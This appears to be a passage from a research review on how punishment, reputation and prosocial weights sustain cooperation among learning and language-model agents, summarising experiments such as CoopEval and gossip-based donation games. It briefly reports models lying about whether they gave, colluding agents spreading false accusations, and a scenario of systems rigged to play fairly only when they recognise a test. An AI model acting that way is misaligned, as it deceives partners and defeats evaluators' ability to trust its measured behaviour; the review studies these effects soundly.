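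When the researchers raised the bonus to 12, so that punishing a defector earned a net reward of 2, all six combinations led to cooperation. Populations with both forms of punishment cooperated most and learned fastest, but had the lowest total reward. Direct punishment with partner choice produced somewhat less cooperation but the highest total reward, followed closely by direct punishment alone.

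The difference came from how much punishment continued after the agents had learned to cooperate. Agents that could punish only their own partners first went through a long period of widespread defection, which gave them plenty of practice at punishing defectors. They learned to leave cooperators alone and punished less as defection declined. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread so early that agents had fewer chances to learn whom to punish, and they kept punishing some cooperators. Agents with both forms of punishment had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

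Dasgupta and Musolesi count the 12-point bonus as part of the population's reward but don't subtract the points needed to provide it. In their totals, punishing a defector loses 1 point, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. If another agent or an institution has to supply the bonus, the loss is 13. Cooperation in these experiments therefore depends on a subsidy that is never deducted from the total reward.

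When the bonus was too small, reputation didn't make up for the payoff agents lost by punishing. Agents learned to choose cooperative partners, but they didn't generally favour punishers, so an agent could get most of the benefit of a good reputation just by cooperating. The failure of partner choice is more surprising, because an earlier study that Dasgupta and Musolesi cite found that learning agents could cooperate by choosing partners on reputation alone. That study based reputation on an agent's latest action, which may be easier to learn from than a score that combines years of cooperation and punishment.

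### Who punishes those who don't punish?

The example with penalties supports a common defence of punishment, that it takes few resources once a norm holds because few agents defect when everyone expects defectors to be punished. *Normative feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2024) provides some evidence for this. In its shared-resource simulation, where agents' moods can evolve, restraint first shaped by punishment could later continue without costly enforcement.

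But agents still have to be willing to punish when a defector appears. A cooperator that leaves punishment to others gets the same protection without giving up any of its own payoff, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out that providing incentives is itself a public good, so agents are tempted to leave it to others.

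The payoffs in Han and colleagues' model show why low costs don't remove the problem. Suppose a punishment takes 3 points from a defector. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector earns 2 points, minus 3 times the share of agents that punish, while cooperators earn about 1 point. Defection therefore earns more than cooperation if fewer than a third of the agents punish.

While there are no defectors, punishers and other cooperators earn the same, so the share of punishers can fall below a third by chance as agents copy one another. When a defector appears, punishers earn slightly less than cooperators that don't punish it, which lowers the punishers' share further. Once that share is below a third, defectors can spread. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) describes the same sequence, in which free-riders first eliminate the punishers and defectors then eliminate the cooperators.

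One response is to punish agents that fail to punish. But this also lowers the punisher's payoff, so agents have a reason to leave it to others, and a further rule would have to punish those that do. Each level of punishment is used less often than the one before, so the losses may become very small, but agents still have an incentive to avoid them.

Reputation could break this chain if agents preferred punishers as partners. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) mentions this proposed solution, although Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents didn't learn to prefer punishers when punishing left the punisher worse off. Making punishment profitable works better in the simulations. Norm followers in the food model gain by robbing known cheaters, and in the donation game an agent saves c by refusing to help a defector. But in an orchard, an agent may lose apples by spending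 time chasing a greedy neighbour.

Another solution is for everyone to pay into a punishment fund before the game begins. Agents that don't contribute are then easy to identify even if nobody has defected yet, so they can be punished as well. This stops agents from relying on others to pay for enforcement, but they have to keep paying into the fund when there is nobody to punish, which removes the saving that made punishment attractive.

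## Do language-model agents respond to reputation?

Language-model agents, unlike those in evolutionary models and reinforcement learning, start with habits learned from human writing, some of which is about whom to trust.

The behaviour of language-model agents is hard to interpret. A model that helps a stranger may have inferred that helping would benefit it, or it may just tend to be agreeable. It may also recognise a game from textbooks and give the standard answer. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before it chooses, but that text doesn't always reliably show what produced the choice.

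### An early donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), copies of one language model played a donation game with each other. Each donor could see what the recipient had done in the previous round and similar information about the recipient's earlier partners.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that the game had a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, a good reputation is worthless because nobody will use it, so a selfish donor refuses to give. If everyone will refuse in the last round, a good reputation is also worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Generosity in such a game therefore can't come from selfish agents reasoning correctly about the future. It may come from habit or from a failure to think ahead.

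Zhu and colleagues tested later models in games of this kind. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly did not give, even when agents could gossip about each other. Some chat models, which answer more directly, gave often. A model may therefore cooperate often in a short game only because it did not take the game's ending into account.

### Records of what partners did

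In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points. To make the games harder to recognise, they left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels.

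The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the traveller's dilemma, and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. The seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

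Tewolde and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time when no mechanism supported cooperation. They then had agents play repeatedly, either with the same partner or with a new one each round. Agents with new partners saw a record of their partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, agents also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own previous games, and so on.

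The researchers told agents that each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, but they actually ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight in the score. The table shows the agents' average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Same partner | Partner's record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
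| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Records helped in three of the four games, but repeated play with one partner helped more in all four. Binding contracts did best, with an average of 0.80.

In the experiment, the fuller record lowered the score in every game, although about two thirds of the total drop came from the trust game. This is surprising, because an agent needs the extra information to tell a selfish refusal from a justified one, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational agents can sustain cooperation with it. They suggest that the models handle long histories badly. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, records that covered fewer rounds tended to produce more cooperation.

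### Why the records did so little

The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet, so a good record brought an agent little benefit.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut their partners 50 to 100 per cent of the time, so they had bad records from the start. Other agents then refused to cooperate with them, which probably damaged those agents' own records, as happens under image scoring.

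The payoffs suggest that early cooperation wasn't worthwhile. In the public goods game with simple records, the two Gemini versions earned about 1.01 per round, barely more than the 1 that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Qwen earned 1.22. If the Gemini versions kept contributing after the first round, other agents were exploiting them despite their good records.

The comparison with repeated play is also uneven. Two cooperative models can do well together in repeated play whatever the other models do, but in the reputation setting every agent keeps meeting new partners from a mixed population, so one erratic model can affect everyone. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that one action was best but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

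The models could cooperate when they saw records in the stag hunt, which doesn't have the same temptation to defect because hunting together is best for both players. The average payoff rose from 3.67 without a mechanism to 4.96 with simple records, out of a possible 5, slightly above the 4.79 under repeated play. Since the models had no general difficulty playing with changing partners, their trouble in the other games probably comes from how they respond to temptation.

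### Gossip in words

Zhu and colleagues replaced the record of actions with written gossip. In their main experiment, a donor decides whether to help, and the recipient then sends a message about the donor to the whole population. The message takes one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Other agents see only the message, not the donor's action.

Each agent uses a language model to write gossip and to decide whether to give. Before doing either, the agent reviews the public messages and its own experience and considers how to serve its own interests. No two agents meet more than once, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly.

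The researchers told agents that the game would continue indefinitely and that a point in the next round was worth 99 per cent of a point now, a discount factor of 0.99. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. In the simple model of indirect reciprocity, c/b is also the minimum chance of recognising a defector that cooperation requires.

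The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Type, according to Zhu and colleagues | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
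| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and welfare also rose. With GPT-4o Mini, for example, the average return over the whole game rose from 5.6 to 15.2. Returns also became much more equal, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.63 to 0.02.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond better to incentives. Their strongest evidence is that these models gave nothing whenever giving couldn't benefit them. With gossip, however, chat and reasoning models were about equally generous, averaging 87 and 85 per cent respectively. Results also varied between games. In a second two-player game with gossip, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated only 23 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's thinking mode again reached 100 per cent.

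Zhu and colleagues' games were short. An agent's image score is its donations minus its refusals, and the scores range from −4 to 4, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. The "infinite" horizon was only described in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that agents responded to the prospect of a long future, but not whether their cooperation would last through one.

### Defectors and false gossip

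Zhu and colleagues then added a greedy agent that never gave and never gossiped. The others gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals spread. This was a fairly easy test of reputation, because the greedy agent couldn't complain about the agents that refused to help it. Refusing it therefore didn't damage their reputations, and the problem of justified refusals hardly arose.

A harder test included two colluding agents that always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience, discounted some of the accusations and gave less to the colluders.

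In another version, donors could describe their own conduct and lie about it. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models refused to give and then claimed to have given, which reduced their own returns in the long run.

The researchers also replaced the written messages with a single digit, either 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, presumably because an agent that received a "1" couldn't tell whether it was praise or a complaint. In a fairer test, the researchers told every agent that 1 was positive and 0 negative, but several models still cooperated less than they did with written gossip.

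Zhu and colleagues conclude that words provide useful context about norms. But a written message, unlike a digit, can combine an account of what the donor did, a judgement of the donor and a hint about what others should do next. Testing a plain statement such as "the donor refused" would help to separate the effect of the facts from that of the judgement.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

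Both studies found that agents usually cooperate more when they have information about past conduct. Their results appear to conflict partly because they used different baselines. Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with repeated play, whereas Zhu and colleagues ruled out repeated meetings and compared gossip with no gossip.

The size of the improvement still differs a great deal, and so does almost everything else about the experiments.

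| Feature | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Six models, mixed | Apparently copies of one model at a time |
| Information | Actions from the last three rounds | A public log of written judgements |
| Game | Four games, all players act at once | Donation game, one donor acts |
| Weight on the next round | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Randomness setting (temperature) | 1 | 0 |

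The mix of models in the population may matter most. Copies of one model tend to interpret the same messages in the same way, especially at a temperature of 0, when a model's answers vary very little. In a mixed population, an agent has to predict how several models will react to its record. GPT-4o played erratically in the mixed population, while the smaller GPT-4o Mini gave 99 per cent of the time in the gossip experiment.

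The form of the information could also explain part of the gap. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately left each agent to draw its own conclusions from the actions it saw. A public message, as in Glaubitz and Fu's model of gossip, instead gives every agent the same verdict.

The prompts also differ. Both sets told agents to pursue their own interests, but requiring agents to write gossip and then reflect on it gives them a strong hint that reputation matters. The gossiping agents' prompts could also include an explanation of the game's equilibria. Zhu and colleagues report that this explanation and the agents' memory of earlier reflections helped some weaker models but weren't the main cause of cooperation.

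The evidence is mixed on whether agents cooperate more when future rounds matter more. A weight of 0.8 on the next round makes all future rounds together count as much as four present ones, and a weight of 0.99 makes them count as much as 99. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with this weight, particularly among reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite in the prisoner's dilemma with reputations, where results tended to be better when the game was less likely to continue.

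The scoring method could contribute to that odd result. The first round makes up about 21 per cent of the score when the chance of continuing is 0.8, and about 30 per cent when it is 0.7. If agents cooperate more before they have any history, a lower chance of continuing raises the score even when their behaviour doesn't change.

To isolate the effect of the population, Tewolde and colleagues would need to run their reputation games with copies of a single model as well as with a mixture. They could also add a written judgement to the same three-round history. Zhu and colleagues would need a version in which everyone sees a factual record of each donor's action, with no tone or opinion. They would also need mixed populations, longer games and some randomness in the models' answers. Both studies should use the same games and the same weight on the future. All the models they tested date from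 2025 or earlier, so the same design would be worth repeating with newer ones.

### Judging others and protecting one's own image

Reputation supports restraint only if agents treat partners with bad records worse and also try to keep their own records good. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviors separately in *SODE*.

They tested five small models with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to follow requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

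Jung and colleagues measured sensitivity to a partner's record by giving the partner, a stranger, a public score between −5 and 5 and a short history to match, then comparing cooperation with high-scoring and low-scoring partners. They measured the agent's concern for its own image by telling it in half the trials that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous.

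| Difference in cooperation rate | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring partner rather than low-scoring | 53 points | 37 points |
| Public choice rather than anonymous | 12 points | 4 points |

Both groups responded much more to their partner's record than to the prospect of having a record themselves. The instruction-tuned models sometimes even cooperated more when their choices were anonymous. Similarly, many models in Tewolde and colleagues' games punished partners with bad records but quickly earned bad records of their own.

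The gap matters because a good record would be valuable among agents like these. A partner's cooperation gives an agent 3 extra points if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects. Among the reasoning models, moving from a low score to a high one would therefore add about 1.6 to 2.1 points per encounter. An agent gives up 1 or 2 points each time it cooperates, depending on what its partner does. It has to cooperate several times to build a high score, but it could recover the lost points if it met enough such partners afterwards.

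None of this explains why the models cooperated with high-scoring strangers. The trial ended after one round, so defecting earned more whatever the partner's score. The models seem to have applied a rule they already had, such as "be good to people who are good". In anonymous trials, however, reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the top score of 5 than against those with 4, perhaps because they saw an easy target.

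When given no information about their partner, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20 per cent. Almost all the models in Tewolde and colleagues' study defected in one-off games. The two studies used different models and instructions, so we can't attribute the difference to reasoning alone.

Jung and colleagues found that adding one sentence could change behaviour in repeated games. They told the agent that maximising its immediate payoff might not give it the highest total score. In the reasoning model they tested, Qwen, this reminder widened the gap between cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners from 53 to 80 points. The instruction-tuned model didn't improve.

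The paper's conclusion describes the sentence as a reminder that present actions affect future reputations. But the sentence didn't mention reputation, and the paper reports its effects only for repeated play with one partner and for groups of anonymous agents. Whether the sentence would make a model more careful about its public image remains untested.

### Language models as judges

A population also needs someone to decide which actions deserve a bad reputation. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make these decisions for their three-player public goods game. In Wei and colleagues' theory, cooperation in groups is easiest to sustain when good agents contribute if both partners are good and withhold if exactly one is bad.

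Each question described one player's action, that player's reputation and the reputations of the two partners. This made twelve cases, and the researchers asked about each 50 times. They called the actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the answers.

Given only the basic facts, both models judged much as image scoring does, approving of nearly all contributions and disapproving of nearly all refusals, whoever the partners were. Wei and colleagues then tried two longer prompts. One summarised what the leading eight rules have in common, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, which might sometimes justify a refusal.

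With both prompts, the models approved more often of refusals and less often of helping bad partners. The change was largest when both players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of the good player's refusal less than half the time, although this situation matters most in the theory.

The models judge agents that help free-riders leniently, which fits Wei and colleagues' description of them as overly forgiving. But, like image scoring, they also penalise good agents that refuse to help free-riders.

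The wording of the questions may have encouraged this pattern. The action labels were neutral, but an example prompt describes X as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome and then asks whether the action is "acceptable". A model could easily rate such a sacrifice as acceptable without rating it as deserving a good reputation. Asking the same model 50 times at a temperature of 0 also tests how consistent its answer is more than how much opinions vary.

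Wei and colleagues didn't run a population under the models' verdicts, so the danger from free-riders is a prediction from theory.

The same weakness could affect gossip. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, the recipient judges the donor, so a defector that gets no help can complain about an agent that was right to refuse it. Cooperation held up against most of the colluders that did this, but the agents in that game could check accusations against their own experience. A central judge model that sees only labels has less information to check them against.

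### When others can't see an agent's morals

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked which moral attitudes would survive among hunter-gatherers. They had GPT-5-mini play eight agents that gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. An agent dies if it runs out of health or reaches the maximum age.

The prompts assigned two agents to each of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them. Reciprocal agents help those who treat others in the same way. Kin-focused agents help only their relatives, and selfish agents help nobody, though they want to have children. Children inherit their parent's type.

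The researchers ran the simulation 20 times, for up to 80 steps. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see each other's moral types, and they had two rounds of talking or sharing before each action. The other settings made food scarce, allowed only one such round, or hid the moral types. The table shows how many runs ended with members of each type still alive. More than one type could survive in a run.

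| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less talking and sharing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. Selfish agents did survive least often overall, in 4 of the 20 runs. But in the baseline, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones, and kin-focused agents did best. The researchers repeated the baseline, but not the other three settings, with two other language models, and it again favoured kin-focused agents.

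The setting with hidden types is the most relevant to reputation, because agents had to judge each other by their conduct. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and lost a useful partner. Universal agents avoided this mistake because they helped everyone, and their behaviour gave others no reason to suspect them. Kin-focused agents benefited for a while, because others trusted them until noticing that they helped only relatives.

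Zhou and colleagues call this the "cost of moral judgement". It favours building concern for others into agents, because an agent that helps its partners regardless of who they are doesn't need accurate information about them. But the evidence for this cost is weak. Universal agents survived in all four hidden-type runs and in four of the eight baseline runs. If hiding the types made no difference, a result this favourable to the hidden setting would still occur about one time in seven.

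The game also makes unconditional helpfulness less risky than it is in the donation game. Agents that hunt together are more likely to succeed and less likely to get hurt, so a helper often benefits immediately. Selfish agents also weakened each other when food was scarce, because they saw other selfish agents as direct competitors and attacked them first.

Because the prompts told agents what to value, the results can't show which morals a language model would adopt by itself. They also don't isolate the effect of reputation. Zhou and colleagues removed the agents' long-term memory in one test, which could have shown how much survival depends on remembering who did what. But they don't report whether this changed which types survived, only that a second model, GPT-5, inferred each agent's type from its behaviour with 78 per cent accuracy, down from 89.

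## How should restraint be built into a model of an artificial agent?

Suppose five agents share an orchard, and one finds a patch with a single apple left. If it takes the apple, it gains 1 point after subtracting its own share of the lost regrowth, and each of the other four loses 1 point. A designer can get the agent to leave the apple in several ways.

With a fixed prosocial weight of a = 0.5, the agent values taking the apple at 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so it leaves the apple. A conditional weight is 0.5 for agents that show restraint and zero for exploiters, which benefit from others' restraint without showing any. A third option is a rule against taking the last apple in a patch. A fourth is reputation. The agent is selfish but expects to lose 3 points through worse treatment if others find out that it took the apple, so it leaves the apple if the chance of discovery is above one third.

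All four agents leave the apple when the others are careful and watching. The table shows what they do in harder cases.

| Design | Nobody is watching | One of the others is an exploiter | The group changes | The harm is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Leaves the apple | Leaves it, unless the exploiter would take it anyway | Same choice if the weight and total harm stay the same | Takes it if the total harm seems to be below 2 |
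| Conditional weight | Leaves it | Leaves it for the sake of the other three, with the same exception | Has to judge each newcomer | Can misjudge the harm, the partners or both |
| Rule | Leaves it | Leaves it, even if the exploiter then takes it | Same choice, even if the new group needs a different rule | Makes no estimate, but a badly written rule affects every choice |
| Reputation | Takes it | Leaves it if enough of the others would respond | Takes it if too few newcomers know or care about its record | Avoids whatever others record as harmful |

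If an exploiter is about to take the apple, leaving it there doesn't save it. An agent with the fixed weight values taking the apple at −1 and letting the exploiter take it at −1 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −2, so it takes the apple.

With one exploiter in the group, the conditional agent still counts a loss of 1.5 for the three careful agents, which outweighs its gain of 1. With three exploiters, it counts a loss of only 0.5, so it takes the apple. Taking it also harms the one remaining careful agent, because an agent in an orchard can't limit the harm to exploiters.

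The choice of scale matters when the group grows. Suppose twenty agents share the orchard and the total harm is still 4. An agent that gives each of the others a weight of 0.5 still leaves the apple. But if the designer instead sets a self-interest share of s = 0.4, the weight on each other agent falls from 0.375 to 0.08, and the agent takes the apple.

A rule can also be too weak. In the standard Harvest game, agents that protect only the last apple in each patch would keep the patch alive but could leave it regrowing at a tenth of its full speed.

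A weight or a rule therefore seems better than reputation when agents often act unseen. A rule suits harm that is easy to recognise but hard to estimate, and a weight suits harm that varies from patch to patch. The judgement about rules rests only on the example, because the experiments below test weights, gifts and fines, but not rules.

### Gifts that depend on the partner

LASE is a learning method in which agents give part of their reward to co-players that help them. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, calculate the share that agent i gives to agent j as

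(actual value − expected value) / ((n − 1) × (best value − worst value)).

All the values are agent i's own estimates of its future reward. The actual value depends on the actions all the agents just took. Agent i calculates the expected value by keeping every other agent's action fixed except j's and averaging over what j might have done, weighted by how likely each action was. It estimates those likelihoods by inferring what j can see and predicting j's behaviour from that. The best and worst values correspond to j's most and least helpful actions. If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

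Suppose four agents are playing Clean Up. Agent i expects a future reward of 10 if agent j cleans, 6 if j waits and 4 if j picks apples. It estimates a 25 per cent chance that j will clean, a 25 per cent chance that j will wait and a 50 per cent chance that j will pick apples, so the expected value is 6. If j cleans, agent i gives j (10 − 6)/(3 × 6), or 22 per cent, of its own current reward. If j waits or picks apples, j gets nothing.

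The formula compares j's action with what agent i expected, so it rewards j for doing better than expected. If agent i were certain that j would clean, the expected value would be 10 and the gift would be zero, so a perfectly reliable cleaner would receive nothing from an agent that predicted its actions perfectly.

The gift also changes the recipient's incentives more than the giver's. Once agent j receives 22 per cent of agent i's reward, j has a selfish reason to help i get more apples. Agent i's objective still counts only what it keeps and what others give it. LASE is therefore closer to rewarding good conduct than to conditional kindness, and it works only if the giver knows what the recipient did. In the orchard example, a LASE agent that nobody could see would gain no gift by leaving the apple.

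In the Clean Up run that Kong and colleagues describe, one of the four LASE agents did all the cleaning. It collected no apples but received the most gifts. The group scored 0.80 for equality, compared with 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's total reward, which collected more. Three equal collectors and a cleaner with nothing would score 0.75, so most of the difference probably comes from three agents collecting apples instead of two.

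A mixed group gives a better test of exploitation. Kong and colleagues grouped three selfish learners with either one LASE agent or one agent that maximised the group's total reward. Both groups earned a similar total. The agent that maximised the total did all the cleaning and earned nothing, whereas the LASE agent's gifts led one of the selfish learners to clean. When the other players followed fixed strategies, LASE gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples.

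### Fines and temporary defection

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses fines instead of the gifts used in LASE. Each agent learns which of a co-player's possible actions would most reduce the agent's own reward and fines those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones. If fining a co-player doesn't reduce its defections, the agent fines it less often.

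In a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 unit takes a net loss of 0.4. If each of the other four would fine a free-rider, contributing is the better choice when each fine is above 0.1. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, agents needed a fine of 0.3 to cooperate fully at every punishment cost tested. A fine of 0.2 was enough only when it cost the punisher 0.4 or less.

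Reducing ineffective fines made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. Against agents programmed always to defect, it saved the punisher from paying for fines that changed nothing. But it also means an exploiter can keep defecting until its punishers reduce their fines.

The method depends heavily on recognising harm. In a foraging game with twelve agents, some could pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently cut the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1. Groups earned 439 points with the trained harm detector and 61 when Tang and colleagues replaced it with an untrained one. Agents could fine only other agents they could see, so this kind of restraint also depends on agents being seen.

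Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, show how much an agent can lose by helping unconditionally. Their agent can't see its partner's rewards, so it estimates them as if the two had swapped places. It then adds this estimate, multiplied by a weight, to its own expected reward.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each player 1, the agent averaged 0.7 points per round against a standard selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. The agent would have scored higher if both had defected.

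A second version also learns a hostile strategy, which subtracts the partner's estimated reward instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of those expected from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent turns hostile for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation. With this version, the same kind of selfish learner cooperated, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round.

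Conditional behaviour didn't have the same advantage in a small two-player version of Clean Up. Pairs with the unconditional agent earned 18 on average, pairs with the switching agent earned 16, and two selfish agents earned 14. With only five runs, the results vary too much to rank the methods confidently. The order makes sense, though, because the switching agent retaliated mainly by freezing its partner for several steps, which also stopped the partner from cleaning.

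Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because with only two, it is clear who defected and whom to punish. In a five-agent orchard, an agent that retaliates by picking more apples punishes everyone.

### Inferring an agent's weight from what it does

If an agent leaves the last apple, it may care about the others or it may not want the apple very much. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these explanations. They assume that agent i maximises

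r_i + (λ/(n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' r),

where r is what each agent wants for itself and λ is its level of altruism. Dividing λ by n − 1 gives the weight a on each other agent. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe λ = 1 as valuing one's own and others' welfare equally, but in a group of five, the agent then gives each of the others only a quarter of the weight it gives itself. Negative values describe agents that want to harm others.

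Watching an agent in one group is provably not enough to recover what it wants, even if the observer already knows λ. Watching it in different groups provides more information, because any explanation of why it leaves apples among careful partners must also explain why it leaves them among greedy ones. When each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the observer can recover its personal rewards up to a constant, even without knowing λ. Adding one agent can be enough, because the observer can then form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice.

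The distinction also matters for training new agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis ran experiments, including a cooking game with antisocial chefs, and found that if altruism was confused with personal wants, an agent trained to help others get what they seemed to want could end up working against them.

The method assumes that agents know what the others want and that λ is the same for every partner. The second assumption rules out the conditional weights above. If an agent is generous to careful partners and indifferent to exploiters, a single λ may describe neither behaviour well.

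### What "guilt" means for GPT-4o

Economists estimate the same kind of weight from people's choices in small games. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, applied this approach to GPT-4o, using a version of the model from August 2024. It played prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, as well as games about trust and about dividing money. The researchers then found the values of α and β that best fit its choices in

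own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead).

Economists call α "envy" and β "guilt". Guilt here means the payoff an agent will give up to reduce its lead over its partner, not a feeling. The full model also has a small "Kantian" term, which scores a strategy by what the agent would earn if its partner also used that strategy.

Lu and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's guilt at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, give 0.67, citing the 2025 version of the same study. The estimate of guilt is high in both versions, but the estimate of envy falls from 0.18, close to the human estimate of 0.16, to 0.04.

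In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, for example, the first player has cooperated. If the second player also cooperates, both get 45 points. If the second player defects, it gets 90 and its partner gets 10, a gap of 80. With a guilt of 0.61, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2, so cooperating is better. With a guilt of 0.24, defecting is worth 70.8, so defecting is better. In this situation, GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time and people cooperated 15 per cent of the time.

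In these estimates, the weight an agent gives its partner's payoff depends on whether the agent is ahead or behind, so a single prosocial weight can't represent it. An agent with a guilt of 0.61 gives its partner's payoff about 1.6 times the weight of its own (0.61/0.39) when it is ahead, and slightly negative weight when it is behind. If GPT-4o behaved this way in an orchard, it might leave the last apple when it had collected more than the others and take it when it had collected less.

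There is good reason to doubt that the estimate would apply to an orchard. In all six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 90 to 100 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated, whereas the human rate ranged from 15 to 50 per cent depending on the payoffs. A fixed habit of cooperating would explain the model's choices about as well as weighing the two payoffs. GPT-4o also cooperated 97 per cent of the time when moving first, although it predicted that other players would do so only 53 per cent of the time.

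Lu and colleagues treat their estimates as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's true preferences. The games involve one partner and state every payoff, while a harvesting agent has to work out delayed harm to several others. The estimates also do not apply to language models in general, since the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated in the same games.

Observation could also affect the estimates. Models in the 2026 experiments by Jung and colleagues cooperated somewhat more on average when told that future opponents would see their choice. This measures the effect of an audience within the game, which may differ from the effect of signs that researchers are testing the model. Chen and colleagues' governance paper considers a developer that cheats by making its system recognise standard games and play them fairly. It suggests varying the payoffs and wording, and treating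 cooperation that doesn't change with the payoffs as a warning sign. Such cooperation doesn't prove intent to cheat, because ordinary GPT-4o also cooperates this way. A more direct test would give the same model the same harvesting task with and without signs that anyone was watching.

### Can one cooperative agent change a group?

Designers often control only some of the agents in a population. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent trained to argue for cooperation could influence the rest. Two teams of five language-model agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each team's members gave their opinions in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate.

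The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. Teams with no trained members cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. The rate rose to 62.2 per cent with one trained member and 95.6 per cent with five.

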